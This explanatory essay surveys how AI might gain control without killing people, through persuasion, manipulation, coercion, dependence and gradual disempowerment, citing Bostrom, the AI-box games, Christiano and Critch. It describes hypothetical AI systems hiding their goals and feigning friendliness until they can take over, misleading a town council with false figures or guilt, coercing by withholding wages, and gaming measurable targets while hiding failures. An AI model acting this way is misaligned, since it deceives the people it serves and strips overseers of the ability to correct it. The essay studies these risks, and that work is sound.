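# Could AI gain control over people without killing them, through persuasion, manipulation or dependence?

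## What control without killing would mean

Loss of control to artificial intelligence (AI) would mean that people could no longer decide what AI systems do, or what happens to people because of those systems. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that governments commissioned after a 2023 summit, uses the term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Some scenarios that researchers discuss end in human extinction, but in others people stay alive, and perhaps comfortable, with little say in what happens to them. This could happen because AI systems persuaded or manipulated people, or because people had come to depend on the systems too heavily to refuse them.

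### Early history of the idea

The idea that machines could control people without killing them is older than the electronic computer. *Darwin Among the Machines* (Samuel Butler, 1863), a letter to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, proposed half in jest that machines were evolving and would one day replace humanity as the dominant creatures on Earth. Butler expected the machines to keep people alive, because they would need people to feed them, repair them and build new ones. They would treat people about as kindly as people treat horses and dogs, and human life would probably improve. Butler nevertheless called for the destruction of every machine. If readers objected that this was impossible, he argued, their objection "proves that the mischief is already done", because it would show that people had built something they could not get rid of and had come to accept it.

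Butler later included the piece in the 1872 novel *Erewhon* as a chapter called "Book of the Machines", according to John Osborne's note *In New Zealand, the young Samuel Butler suggests the Darwinian rise*. The mathematician Alan Turing referred to the novel around 1951 in *Intelligent machinery, a heretical theory*, a lecture to a society in Manchester. Turing reasoned that thinking machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another, so people should expect them to take control at some stage, as in Butler's story.

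In E. M. Forster's short story *The Machine Stops* (1909), people lose control to a machine with no evident wish to rule. The worldwide Machine feeds, clothes and houses people in separate rooms and carries their conversations. Each worker knows one set of duties, and nobody understands the whole. A Central Committee announces changes, but it is only giving way to pressures that nobody can trace. "No one confessed the Machine was out of hand," Forster writes. When the music and the bathwater go bad, people complain, then get used to it. When the Machine stops, they die in great numbers. Dissenters risk being expelled to the surface, which they expect to kill them, but most people never encounter force.

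Bengio and colleagues distinguish between *active* and *passive* loss of control, a distinction similar to the one between the two stories. In active loss of control, AI systems themselves undermine human control, for example by evading their overseers. In passive loss of control, wide adoption of AI undermines human control because people rely on it too much for decisions and other important functions. One version of passive loss of control is gradual disempowerment, the hypothesis that people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces them there.

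### A test for control

Control is the power to decide what happens when interests conflict, including the practical ability to refuse, correct or switch off a system. This suggests testing for control by asking who prevails when people and an AI system want different things, and whether the people can still withdraw. Here, a system "wants" something if it behaves as though it were pursuing a goal, which doesn't imply that it has feelings. Researchers call a system *misaligned* when it pursues aims that its developers and users did not want.

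The second part matters because when a company and its AI adviser favour the same plan, nobody can tell from the decisions alone which of them is in charge. The ability to withdraw is easier to check, since people can switch the system off for a month and see whether they cope.

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, object that even writers who discuss loss of control at length rarely define control. They define it without mentioning power over AI at all. Control, for them, is the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that would not come about anyway, and to achieve them reliably. It has four requirements:

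- People must be able to set goals and change them.
- They need a working loop of sensing what is going on, deciding what to do and intervening.
- They need enough capacity to deal with disturbances. A household with a weak boiler loses control of its room temperature in a blizzard, however accurate the thermostat.
- The people and systems they rely on must pursue goals that fit their own.

Under this definition, people can lose control without any AI gaining it. For example, Chin and colleagues mention courts swamped with AI-generated fake evidence. They add that control is always relative to a particular person or group and a particular level of goal, and that people often regain it, as a driver does after a skid. *Disempowerment* is people's loss of the ability to steer their own lives or institutions, whether or not anyone intended it, whereas an AI system gains control only if its aims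 prevail over people's. Chin and colleagues summarise a scheme by Bales that makes a similar distinction. Of its three categories, only *domination* by definition involves AI systems actively exercising power over people. Under *incapacitation*, AI systems undermine people's power to get what they value, and under *disenfranchisement*, they play the key role in determining humanity's future.

The test would miss control by an AI system that changed what people want, because the conflict would disappear and people would seem to prevail every time. Butler saw this when he described humanity as "absolutely acquiescent in our bondage". Chin and colleagues can handle this case more easily, because they count it as a loss of control when someone swaps productive goals for ones that threaten their deeper aims, as when recommendation software radicalises a social media user. The test therefore has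 to compare the outcome with what people would have chosen if they could have inspected the influence on them. Nobody can observe that choice directly, so experimenters approximate it by comparing people who talked to an AI with similar people who did not.

### Persuasion, manipulation, coercion and dependence

*Persuasion* is any communication meant to change what someone believes or does. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, uses the word in much the same broad sense and divides persuasion by method. In *rational persuasion*, the persuader is open about the goal and offers facts, reasons and evidence, and succeeds only if these survive the listener's scrutiny. *Manipulation* bypasses or weakens the listener's ability to reason, for example through false urgency or guilt. *Deception*, deliberately causing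 a false belief, is a form of manipulation.

*Coercion* forcibly takes options away but leaves the victim's reasoning intact. Akbulut and colleagues also distinguish *nudging*, which changes how options are presented, for instance by making one of them the default. *Dependence* is reliance so great that doing without the system would cause major losses or no longer be possible. It need not involve any communication.

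Researchers disagree about several of these borders. One hard case is a speaker who states only true facts but hides their purpose. Akbulut and colleagues tested this in one experimental condition by giving a model a covert goal and telling it not to invent misinformation or deceive. A listener can check each fact from such a model but cannot see why it chose those facts and left out others. This is not rational persuasion, which requires openness about goals, but it is harder to say whether it bypasses the listener's reasoning and so counts as manipulation. Measuring whether people change their minds does not settle the question, because a change of mind looks the same whatever caused it. Akbulut and colleagues therefore call their outcome measure "persuasive" rather than "manipulative" efficacy.

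Another dispute is about intention. Akbulut and colleagues write of "deliberately" subverting someone's reasoning, but it is unclear what an AI system does deliberately. Bengio and colleagues avoid this problem by defining deception as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others, which assumes nothing about inner states. Under this definition, a chatbot could deceive its users without planning to.

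In Akbulut and colleagues' view, manipulation always does some harm as a process, because it fails to respect a person's own deliberation, whether or not it also leads to a bad outcome. European Union law is mainly concerned with the outcome. Article 5 of its AI Act prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only where these cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The process view fits questions of control better, because a person whom an AI manipulates into a lucky investment is richer but did not really make the decision.

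### A town council and its budget

Suppose a town council asks an AI system to draft its yearly budget, the system proposes closing the library to pay for road repairs, and the council votes yes. Whether the AI has any control depends on why the council agreed.

Perhaps the advice was good. The system set out what the library costs, how many residents use it and what the roads will cost if the town waits. The treasurer checked the figures, and two councillors argued the other side. In that case the council has control, and it would still have control after accepting such advice ten years in a row, so long as it could have voted no and written a different budget.

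Now suppose the system understated the number of library users. In Chin and colleagues' terms, the council's control loop failed at the sensing stage. If the system gave the false number to get the roads built, its aim prevailed and it controlled this one item, though a librarian with a visitor count could end that control at the next meeting. If the number was an error, the council lost control of the item but nobody gained it. If the company that sells the system had tuned it to favour road builders, the company controlled the item.

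The system could also have manipulated the council while giving it accurate figures. The night before the vote, it might have repeatedly told a wavering member that any child hurt on a broken road would be that member's fault. The member would have known the facts, but the pressure would have distorted their decision. As with the false number, the system would have got its way on one vote, and the council could reopen the matter once its members had had time to think.

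Coercion would work differently. If the system also ran the payroll, it might withhold wages until the council voted its way. The councillors would understand their position but have no acceptable way out. The AI would have control for as long as the threat held, but the town would know it had an opponent.

In the case of dependence, nobody misleads or threatens anyone. The town's accountants left years ago, the council never replaced them, and no one there can balance a budget before the legal deadline without the system. Suppose the councillors tell the system they want to keep the library. If it redrafts the budget, they still decide the result, although they rely on its continued obedience. If it doesn't, they have no way to make it. If the cause is a fault or a rule that the vendor built in, the town is disempowered even though no AI is pursuing anything, much as in Forster's story.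 If the cause is an aim of the system's own, the AI has control in the full sense.

Dependence on a system becomes worrying when people cannot do without it and it also settles questions on which they disagree, such as whether a town should fund libraries or roads. Towns depend on electricity too, but this doesn't give the power grid control over them, because the grid makes no such decisions.

### From one decision to a whole society

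Any large group gets things done by handing decisions to others. In an example from Chin and colleagues, a delivery company leaves the driving to its drivers and still controls whether the parcels arrive on time. They cite Di Nucci's "control paradox", the observation that keeping control of a large goal can require giving up control of smaller ones. People who defer in this way keep control as long as they choose it freely and can take the decision back. But they can lose the ability to take it back without anyone deciding to give it up. A town council that goes one year without an accountant can hire one the next, but after fifteen years there may be no one left who knows how the town's accounts work.

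Controlling a society also takes much more than influencing one person. An AI that misled a single councillor would still have to get past the other members, the auditor, the local newspaper, the courts and the voters. Chin and colleagues count such checks as part of a democracy's capacity to correct its mistakes, and note that this capacity would shrink if elections were too far apart or if nobody could remove a leader mid-term. So an experiment in which a chatbot changes people's minds, or a count of conversations in which users hand over their judgement, shows one thing AI might need to take control of a country, but not that it could do so.

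If the same system, or several systems with the same slant, also advises the auditor, drafts the newspaper's reports and answers the voters' questions, these checks would tend to fail together. Akbulut and colleagues raise the related possibility that manipulation that harms each person only slightly could add up to large harm across a society. A society could also lose control without anyone in it being foolish. Every town in a country might have sound reasons to let its accountants go, and the country would then have no one able to audit the system.

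### How the three routes could feed one another

Persuasion, manipulation and dependence are separate ways people could lose control to AI, but each can lead to the others. Dependence is likely to begin with sound advice, because a council that gets good budgets from an AI system has little reason to pay for a finance department. Once the department is gone, manipulation becomes easier because no one is left to notice a false figure. A system pursuing a larger role could also gain it through manipulation, for instance by exaggerating the risk of leaving a task to people.

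Dependence also strengthens honest persuasion. If a council with no staff of its own considers switching the system off, the system can truthfully warn that services would fail. The councillors could examine that argument, find no flaw and keep the system, and they would be reasoning well. Butler's objector, who thinks the machines can't be destroyed, may be in the same position.

Manipulation can also undermine persuasion and dependence. A council that catches its AI system in a lie has reason to distrust the system's next proposal and to start hiring staff again. An AI that sought lasting influence would therefore have a reason to stay honest while people could check its work, so a record of good advice cannot by itself show whether a system would defer to people once they could no longer check it.

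## The view that an AI could take power by influencing people

Some writers on AI safety think a misaligned AI could gain control of a country or the world mainly by getting people to act for it. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) describes the worry that an AI not yet able to act in the world by itself could convince people to act on its behalf. The online essay *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* makes the case at greater length and takes much of its evidence from the history of dictators.

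### The argument step by step

The argument starts with an AI whose aims people would block if they knew about them. The AI has to pursue a goal over months or years, foresee that people would object, and hide the goal in the meantime, so a faulty chatbot would not be enough. Whether training produces such systems is a separate question, and the rest of the argument assumes that it does.

Such an AI would need access to computers and institutions, money, people to do physical work, and protection from anyone who wanted to switch it off, and it would lack most of these. This premise assumes a limit on what machines can do, because an AI with enough capable robots would need few people for physical work. One reader of the essay asked what an AI could do with power if it still needed people to run civilisation. Another answered that it would convince everyone it was safe, speed up the spread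 of robots that could replace people, and only then take over.

People can supply everything on the list. Officials grant access, customers and investors provide money, workers do physical jobs, and people who value a system will defend it. Dictators have obtained all of this, though each had only one body and depended on others to carry out orders. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* points out that twentieth-century dictators could make their subjects build whatever the military needed, and that Stalin got the atomic bomb. An AI could back one or more ambitious people and give more help to those who made progress. It would have to recognise who was likely to succeed and be useful to them for years. It would also have to keep their loyalty once they had power, which human kingmakers have often failed to do.

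The last premise is that influence takes fewer resources than force and attracts less attention. People whom an AI has persuaded think the decision was their own and see no reason to resist. For this to work, the AI must judge whom it can safely approach, since anyone who became suspicious could report it.

If all this holds, a misaligned AI could gain power through people, though this isn't necessarily its most likely route. According to the essay, a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people at almost everything, would probably have much quicker ones. The essay uses the dictators to show that at least one route exists, because people have already taken it.

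### Why an AI might persuade better than people do

Burtell and Woodside (2023), in *Artificial Influence*, give several reasons why an AI might out-persuade even people who work at it:

- An AI can write many drafts and send the one most likely to work, as a politician might choose among speeches from a team of writers.
- It doesn't tire or lose patience, so it might do well in long police interrogations, or with people whom others find hard to talk to.
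- Its conversations cost little. A doctor who wants a patient to exercise may not see them again for months, but an AI could check in as often as works best.
- It can take on any role. If it answers as a mental health professional would, people may trust it more than they should.
- It can learn from one conversation what to try in the next, and may talk to more patients than any doctor ever will.

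Most of these are advantages of quantity. Writing a hundred drafts helps only if the AI can predict which one will persuade a particular reader, and to learn that it needs to know how earlier drafts affected their readers. It can see at once whether someone agreed, but it may take months to learn whether they still agree. A commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* mentions this slow feedback as an obstacle to training. The commenter also suspects that evolution has made people good at persuasion because it helped their ancestors to reproduce, whereas mathematics did not. If so, AI should overtake people in mathematics first.

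Burtell and Woodside also list disadvantages an AI has in persuading people. It has no body language, and it lacks first-hand experience, so it cannot taste the food in a restaurant it recommends. People may distrust a new technology, or the company or government behind it, though they might also trust machines more than they trust each other. Voice and video have since made the lack of body language less of a disadvantage, but AI still lacks first-hand experience.

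### How persuasive it would have to be

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* lists six "superpowers" that would help an AI take over the world, according to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter. One is social manipulation, which the AI would use to win support, steer people's choices and escape their control. The others are strategy, hacking, technology research, making money and improving its own intelligence. An ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. An AI that could out-argue any living politician would not qualify if all the politicians, journalists and other AIs together could still outdo it.

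In Bostrom's scenario, the AI first improves itself, which may give it the other superpowers. It then prepares in secret while pretending to be friendly, and finally carries out its plan in the open. Influence over people matters most during the secret stage. After that, the AI may no longer need people.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis objected that a large gain in intelligence need not bring a similar gain in power. Davis noted that animal brains grew a great deal before humans appeared without any such effect, and suggested that a superintelligence might be to people as an elephant is to a mouse. The same doubt applies to persuasion, since the most intelligent people are not always the most persuasive.

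*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* sets a much lower bar, as its title suggests. An AI would need to do only what a few people have done, perhaps somewhat better. Another online essay, *levels of superpersuasion*, provides a scale on which to place this claim:

| Level | What the AI could get people to do | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Subhuman | Accept well-supported claims, though a good salesman could do more | Little, as AI has probably reached it |
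| Ordinary human | Whatever a friend or the best local car dealer could | People often persuade by offering money, status or company, which an AI lacks by default |
| Charismatic leader | Devote their lives to a new cause | Such leaders depend on circumstances and mass publicity |
| Charismatic leader with a separate message for each person | The same, but across a whole population | About a hundred types of message may work as well as millions |
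| Hypnotic | Some things they would never normally do | Human hypnosis seems to need willing subjects |
| Full control of behaviour | Anything their bodies can do | Brains may be too chaotic or complex to steer through words |

The essay considers it unlikely that AI would surpass the leader by using personalised messages. It quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who is confident that no intelligence could write ten words that would make him commit suicide. Caplan is probably right, but the takeover argument doesn't depend on such words, since Lenin took power without them.

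### The AI-box experiments

In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned of AI takeover, tried to show that talk alone could free an AI from confinement. Yudkowsky played an AI confined to a computer, and another person played a gatekeeper who could release it. They exchanged typed messages for at least two hours. If the gatekeeper did not release the AI, Yudkowsky would pay $10 in the first game and $20 in the second.

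Under the rules Yudkowsky later wrote down, the AI player may use any argument or emotional pressure but may not offer real money or make real threats. The gatekeeper must release the AI deliberately, so typing the words by accident doesn't count. The gatekeeper may refuse for any reason or none, as long as they keep talking. Neither player may reveal the conversation unless both agree.

*AI-Box Experiment*, a short history of the game, reports five runs, three of which the AI side won. Other people have since played it with mixed results. The gatekeeper gave in during the game described in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper*, but the AI player lost in *i played as ai in ai box and it was generally frustrating*.

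These games prove little, and Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". There were few games, and Yudkowsky's policy was to play only against people who recommended boxing AI and said they could not imagine giving in. Because the games were secret, nobody else can judge whether the winning arguments would work on a real guard, who would have far more to lose than a player. The AI side's defeats are just as uninformative, because the gatekeeper knew the other player was human, and a more capable AI might have won.

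The rules also remove the defences that matter most against an AI trying to hold power over a society. A gatekeeper may not consult friends or a committee. If the gatekeeper asks for a week to think, the AI player can declare that the week has passed. One reader of the losing player's account said they would respond to a real AI by sleeping on its argument and asking other smart people about it. *Levels of superpersuasion* adds that prisoners generally fail to talk their way out, even though prison security is imperfect.

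Developers have not isolated AI from the public. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), OpenAI's chief executive said that a tenth of the world would use ChatGPT that week. An AI with hidden aims would already have people to talk to, but it would lack their lasting support.

### Forecasts of superhuman persuasion

Persuasion by AI could matter before any system came near Bostrom's threshold. In *Persuasion Tools*, Kokotajlo (2020) considered software that companies, governments and ideological movements might use to influence people, such as news feeds, chatbots, and "coaches" that advise someone during a conversation. None of these tools needs goals of its own. Kokotajlo expected the tools to advance slowly, defences to improve, and society's reasoning to get moderately worse. Kokotajlo thought even that could be dangerous,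 because a society that reasons badly is slower to notice and solve its problems with AI. If human propaganda had already left people unable to agree that a misaligned AI was a threat, the AI might not need to win them over.

Sam Altman made a bolder forecast in October 2023, when he wrote that AI would be capable of "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence", and that this might have "very strange outcomes". Two years later, The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sam Altman warned of AI's "superhuman persuasion" in 2023* (2025) declared the forecast correct, citing people who had become intensely attached to chatbots, chatbots that had reinforced users' delusions, and lawsuits from bereaved parents. These harms are serious, but they are weak evidence of superhuman persuasion. In many of the cases, the chatbot went along with what a vulnerable person already felt or believed,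 which takes much less skill than changing the mind of someone who disagrees.

By mid-2026, AI models had outperformed champion debaters and professional canvassers at changing opinions in text conversations. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, still placed AI somewhere between the median person and the median professional at a broader kind of persuasion that includes building relationships, influencing crowds and inventing ideologies. Linch gave more weight to AI's modest visible effects in the world than to experiments. Altman's forecast has therefore come true for short debates but not for persuasion as a whole, and taking over a country would require the broader skill. Others still expect AI to acquire that skill, including Elon Musk, who predicted in October 2026 that persuasive superintelligences would win over many people at once, perhaps including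 himself.

Altman's concern has moved away from AI that seeks power. In the 2025 interview, he found it scarier that a model might "accidentally take over the world" by subtly convincing everyone of something without intending to. The interviewer, the economist Tyler Cowen, was less worried because, in his experience as a professor, people are hard to persuade.

### From changing minds to holding power

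The weakest step in the argument is the one from changing opinions in a conversation to holding power. Someone who agrees with an AI a little more after talking to it won't necessarily obey it. To hold power, the AI would need people to keep doing what it wanted for years, even when it was somewhat against their interests, and while their friends, newspapers and rival AIs gave them reasons to stop.

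*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* reports an objection from a friend of its author, who thinks there is something like an efficient market for power. If power were easy to seize, someone would already have seized it, and people resist anyone who begins to gain too much. People also notice strange events and adapt, whereas software stays vulnerable until someone repairs it. Rasputin's career fits this view. According to *levels of superpersuasion*, his influence over the Russian royal couple depended largely on their belief that he could heal their sick son, and stronger-willed people ended it by murdering him.

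The reply is that competition for power has often failed to stop people from seizing or keeping it. Revolutions are common, and several dictators held power until they died. Lenin failed for years before the First World War gave him an opening, and an AI could wait too. If success is partly luck, the AI could support many candidates and drop the ones who failed. But each candidate might expose it. A failed revolutionary usually discredits one movement, whereas if an AI were caught preparing a coup, users could stop trusting every copy of the model. Supporting many candidates therefore helps only if the AI is very good at avoiding detection.

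Lenin, Hitler and Napoleon are imperfect precedents for gaining control through influence alone. They won followers with speeches, but they also used soldiers and police against people who were not convinced. Their careers suggest that persuasion can bring someone to power, but that keeping it also takes coercion. An AI that followed their example would have to become conspicuous at some point.

An AI seeking power through influence would also have a harder time if people compared notes, especially if it told each person something different. In the board game Diplomacy, seven players make and break alliances through private messages, so they can ask one another what a third player has promised. Burtell and Woodside describe how Cicero, an AI that Meta built for the game, finished first in an eight-game online tournament against 21 people. Cicero could thus gain power in the game by talking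 to people who were also talking to each other. But the tournament had a fixed end, and the players had no reason to distrust Cicero as a machine because they learned only afterwards that it was an AI. In a more telling experiment, which would run for months, participants would know that they were dealing with an AI and could consult each other and a rival system. The researchers would measure whether participants kept making sacrifices for the AI.

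Rival AIs would matter less in Bostrom's version of the argument than in the more modest one. Bostrom's version requires one system to exceed the rest of civilisation combined, an enormous lead that would leave its rivals unable to stop it. If the system is only slightly better than the best human persuaders, other AIs will probably be about as good, and one of them could warn users about misleading messages. Burtell and Woodside consider this defence promising though far from ready. It would fail if people didn't consult the second AI, or if the rival AIs shared the same slant. Burtell and Woodside also fear that if machines held most of society's persuasive power, people's beliefs could come to follow those of machines.

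Supporters of the argument reply that an AI would not need to persuade a whole society, and that a few well-placed people might be enough, beginning with the leaders of AI companies. They also say that some users with "AI psychosis", a loose term for delusions that develop in long chatbot conversations, already act for a chatbot even when doing so seriously harms them. These users show that chatbots can inspire devotion, but they have not brought any AI much power, and people in distress are unlikely to make effective agents. One commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* imagines a likeable AI, not necessarily a very clever one, that brings together several talented people who would otherwise never have cooperated. The same commenter has noticed that young technical professionals, who would be the most useful recruits, seem fairly resistant to becoming attached to AI.

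A more convincing reply assumes an AI with less skill at persuasion but much more competence. *Levels of superpersuasion* suggests that an AI could gain great influence by running a company or a government much better than people can. People could compare notes without weakening its influence, because they would mostly tell each other how well it worked, and rival AIs might agree. The AI could then gain access, money and defenders without misleading anyone about its performance, though it would have to hide what it meant to do with them. The scenario also depends on people giving up the means to take back the decisions they hand to it.

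*Partial value takeover without world takeover* makes the weaker claim that AI systems with unusual values could shape the future by gradually changing what people value, without ever taking over. People would still hold office and be able to switch the AI off, but they would be less and less inclined to use those powers against it.

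## The view that people could lose control though no AI seeks it

People could also lose control to AI systems that have no plan to take it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* that small, steady improvements in AI could gradually disempower people, without a sudden jump in ability or any AI seeking power.

### Why institutions serve people

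Economies, cultures and states mostly give people something close to what they want. Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons for this. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and the systems can't run without people. Factories need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and a television channel needs viewers. People can withhold their work, attention or consent, so those in charge have to offer something in return. This dependence on people is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

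Dictatorships show the effect of the second reason alone. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a blog post that supports the argument, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that dictators with physical control of a country still had to keep their subjects alive and fit to work and fight, and had to worry about rebellion.

People influence what companies do by working for them and buying from them. An employer who treats staff badly loses them, and a product that nobody wants fails. If AI did the work, employers would not need to attract staff. People without wages would also have less to spend, so companies would have more reason to produce for each other and for whoever owned the machines.

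In culture, ideas have so far needed living, working people to spread them, so a movement that told its members to stop eating would not last long. Once AI systems write the songs, news and arguments and keep people company, a harmful idea could keep spreading whatever happened to its believers. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a mostly sceptical online review of the paper, accepts this point but argues that people would still be the audience, and that they would see AI content harming others and copy those who did well. This defence depends on the economy, because an audience without money has little influence over what is produced for it.

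Politicians might ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and even what the existing law is. People could come to see human judgement as a source of delay or a security risk. The state would also need fewer clerks, police officers and soldiers, who are best placed to refuse an order.

Losing control in one area makes the others harder to defend. Suppose voters ask their government for a law to protect jobs. Companies that save money by replacing staff with AI can spend some of it on lobbying and advertising against the law, and if they win, they have more to spend the next time. A government might also use AI to shape public opinion, which would make it harder for citizens to organise. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people would notice the problem but couldn't simply stop it, because the tools they would normally use to fix one institution would be getting weaker too.

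### From lay-offs to weaker voters

In a hypothetical country, taxes on wages raise 60 of every 100 units of public revenue, and taxes on companies and property raise the rest. An insurer replaces its claims staff with AI and cuts its prices. Its rivals do the same or lose customers, and other industries follow. Total wages fall by three quarters, so at the old tax rates they bring in 15 units instead of 60. The government makes up the missing 45 by taxing AI companies, whose profits have grown. Companies and property now supply 85 of every 100 units.

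At the next budget, the finance minister worries more about an AI company moving abroad than about a strike, which would hardly stop anything. Citizens can still vote, but they have lost most of their ways to pressure the government between elections.

Some steps in this chain have better support than others:

| Step | Reason to expect it | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Firms replace staff | Competition punishes firms that keep more expensive people | AI becomes better and cheaper at nearly all work, including any new jobs |
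| Wages and wage taxes shrink | This follows if the first step goes far enough | The state does not protect or subsidise jobs on a large scale |
| The state lives on AI companies | It needs revenue, and they have the money | The companies cannot escape the tax collector |
| Voters' bargaining power falls | States that live on resource income offer a comparison | Votes, courts and protest are weak without economic pressure behind them |

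Kulveit and colleagues argue for the first and last steps and mostly assume the third. The first also rests on a forecast about AI's abilities that the paper does not try to prove. (How far economies and governments already rely on AI is a separate, empirical matter.)

For the last step, they compare such a country to a *rentier state*, one funded by oil or another resource instead of taxes on its people's work. A government with oil wells has less need of a skilled or contented population, and many oil-rich governments are autocratic. But Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so established institutions may survive a change in the source of government income. The comparison may also understate the danger, because an oil state still needs people to run its offices and police its streets, while AI might do both jobs.

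Mowshowitz doubts that the link between taxes and representation matters much, since many people who pay little or no income tax still vote. Mowshowitz thinks ordinary people's leverage comes mostly from their ability to strike, rebel or simply not show up for work. If so, replacing workers would weaken voters directly, even without any change in who pays taxes. The problem would also be harder to solve with money, because a government could tax AI companies heavily and pay everyone a generous income, but its citizens would still be unable to strike.

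Retired people are an obvious counterexample, since many governments look after them well even though they don't work. However, they live among workers who have retired parents and expect to retire themselves. Nobody knows how a government would treat its people if almost all of them had stopped working and relied on it for support.

Even if every step of the argument holds, it shows that voters would become weak without showing that AI would be in control. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes this objection in detail. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If AI systems do earn wages, cheap copying could push those wages down to the cost of running the systems, and governments could tax anything above that. A few people would then be very powerful. Most of the population would still be disempowered, but other people would be in charge.

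Whether gradual disempowerment counts as an existential catastrophe depends on how narrowly the term is defined. A reader commenting on Mowshowitz's post agrees with two critics, Ryan Greenblatt and Fabien Roger, that it is a problem but not an existential threat by itself. The reader adds that this is only because humanity's potential would technically survive even if one billionaire took over the Earth and killed almost everyone else.

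### How owners and officials could lose control too

For AI to end up in control, the owners and officials would have to lose their power as well. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes one way this could happen. Machine learning is good at achieving goals that people can measure quickly, because a system can try many strategies and keep whatever works. A system can learn this way to persuade a voter to choose a candidate, but it can't learn by trial and error to help him work out whether that candidate would create the kind of society he wants.

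Institutions would give AI systems measurable stand-ins for what people want. Companies would aim for profit, police forces for fewer complaints, and lawmakers for laws that seem to help. The stand-ins would work fairly well at first, but as the systems improved, they would find ways to raise the score without doing the job, for example by hiding police failures and suppressing complaints. When investors tried to use their profits to change the world, their advisers would manipulate them into thinking they had succeeded.

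People would correct the measures for a while, but eventually the system would become too complicated for them. They would then have AI correct the measures too, and give it another measurable goal for that task. Christiano thinks there might never be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong. Many people would be getting richer, and a country that slowed down would fall behind its rivals.

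In Christiano's account, owners lose power through manipulation even though none of the systems is trying to rule. He presents this as the result of failing at *intent alignment*, which means building AI that tries to do what its users want, whereas Kulveit and colleagues think success at this would not be enough. The second half of Christiano's essay is closer to the usual takeover story, because it describes AI systems that do seek influence and behave well only until they would gain more by stopping. In one bloodless version, military leaders find that nobody carries out their order, and then that their emergency response fails in the same way.

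Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) puts more weight on competition between firms. In Critch's story, companies buy software that helps managers, then let it manage. Companies that automate less fall behind. The most automated ones begin to trade mainly with each other, forming what Critch calls a "production web", and soon replace their remaining workers, who leave with generous retirement packages. Goods become very cheap, so regulators find it hard to show in court that anyone has been harmed. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies are serving people or just keeping them quiet.

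Critch tells the story three times. In one version managers lose their jobs first, in another engineers do, and in the third the banks automate along with everyone else. All three end the same way, which is Critch's main point. A group walking to a restaurant will get there whoever is in front, even if one person wanders off. If competition works the same way, repairing or shutting down one AI system would not change where society was heading. To do that, people would have to make the competition itself less intense.

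All three versions end in extinction, after the machines have used up farmland, drinking water or oxygen, but people lose control well before that. In the third version, governments find that they can't close the production web without a civil war against the companies and the people who depend on those companies to survive. No AI has threatened anyone to create this extreme dependence.

Critics asked why a company loyal to its shareholders would ever do this, since it could automate everything, trade as efficiently as its rivals and give its owners the proceeds. Critch replied that organisations whose only plan is to acquire more resources tend to beat those that also spend resources on things people value. That tendency is plausible, but the reply doesn't show how large the advantage is. Companies whose owners consumed a small part of the profits might fall behind only slowly.

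*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes a different ending. Its *accumulative* hypothesis is that many smaller harms from AI, which can make each other worse, wear down a society's ability to recover until an event it would once have survived causes it to collapse for good. In a scenario set in 2040, AI-generated fakes make public debate nearly impossible, criminals break into household devices, governments watch everyone, and automation has removed almost 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. People cause some of these harms deliberately, by using AI for fraud, propaganda and attacks.

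Kulveit and colleagues describe institutions that keep running but no longer serve people, whereas in Kasirzadeh's scenario institutions collapse, which leaves nobody in control, including AI. The two could still combine, because a society whose citizens have lost their influence would find it harder to repair the damage from a collapse. Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the mechanisms in both accounts.

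### Would loyal AIs prevent it?

The most direct objection is that AI systems loyal to their users would warn them. Suppose a chief executive plans to let AI run the whole company. A loyal and capable AI tells the executive that the plan would leave the board with no real power within five years. The executive doesn't want that and chooses another plan. Wanting to keep one's own position is reason enough to do this, even without public spirit. Shareholders, board members and heads of government all have that motive and the formal power to act on it.

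*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* adds that only a few countries and companies lead in AI, so a few dozen people could agree to slow down. They would deal with each other repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier, and honest AI could help them negotiate. Because the loss of control would be gradual, they would also have time to see it coming.

Kulveit and colleagues reply that making each AI follow its designers' intentions is not enough. One reason is that organisations, rather than individuals, build and deploy most AI. An AI loyal to a company's growth may not be loyal to its customers, its staff or even its chief executive, who already has to do much of what the company's position requires. A second reason is that a loyal AI would respect its user's wish to ignore bad news. The main reason is competition, which can lead each user to make a choice that no user would want everyone to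 make.

A defender of the paper illustrated this with two rival teams, each made up of people and a loyal AI. Team A's people ask their AI to make the team as powerful as possible by the end of the week. Team B's people ask for the same, on condition that they stay in charge. If that condition limits B's power at all, A gets ahead. The defender assumed that only the stronger team survives, so the survivors are the people who gave up control. A's AI might have warned its people of this, but they could still have gone ahead for fear of losing to B.

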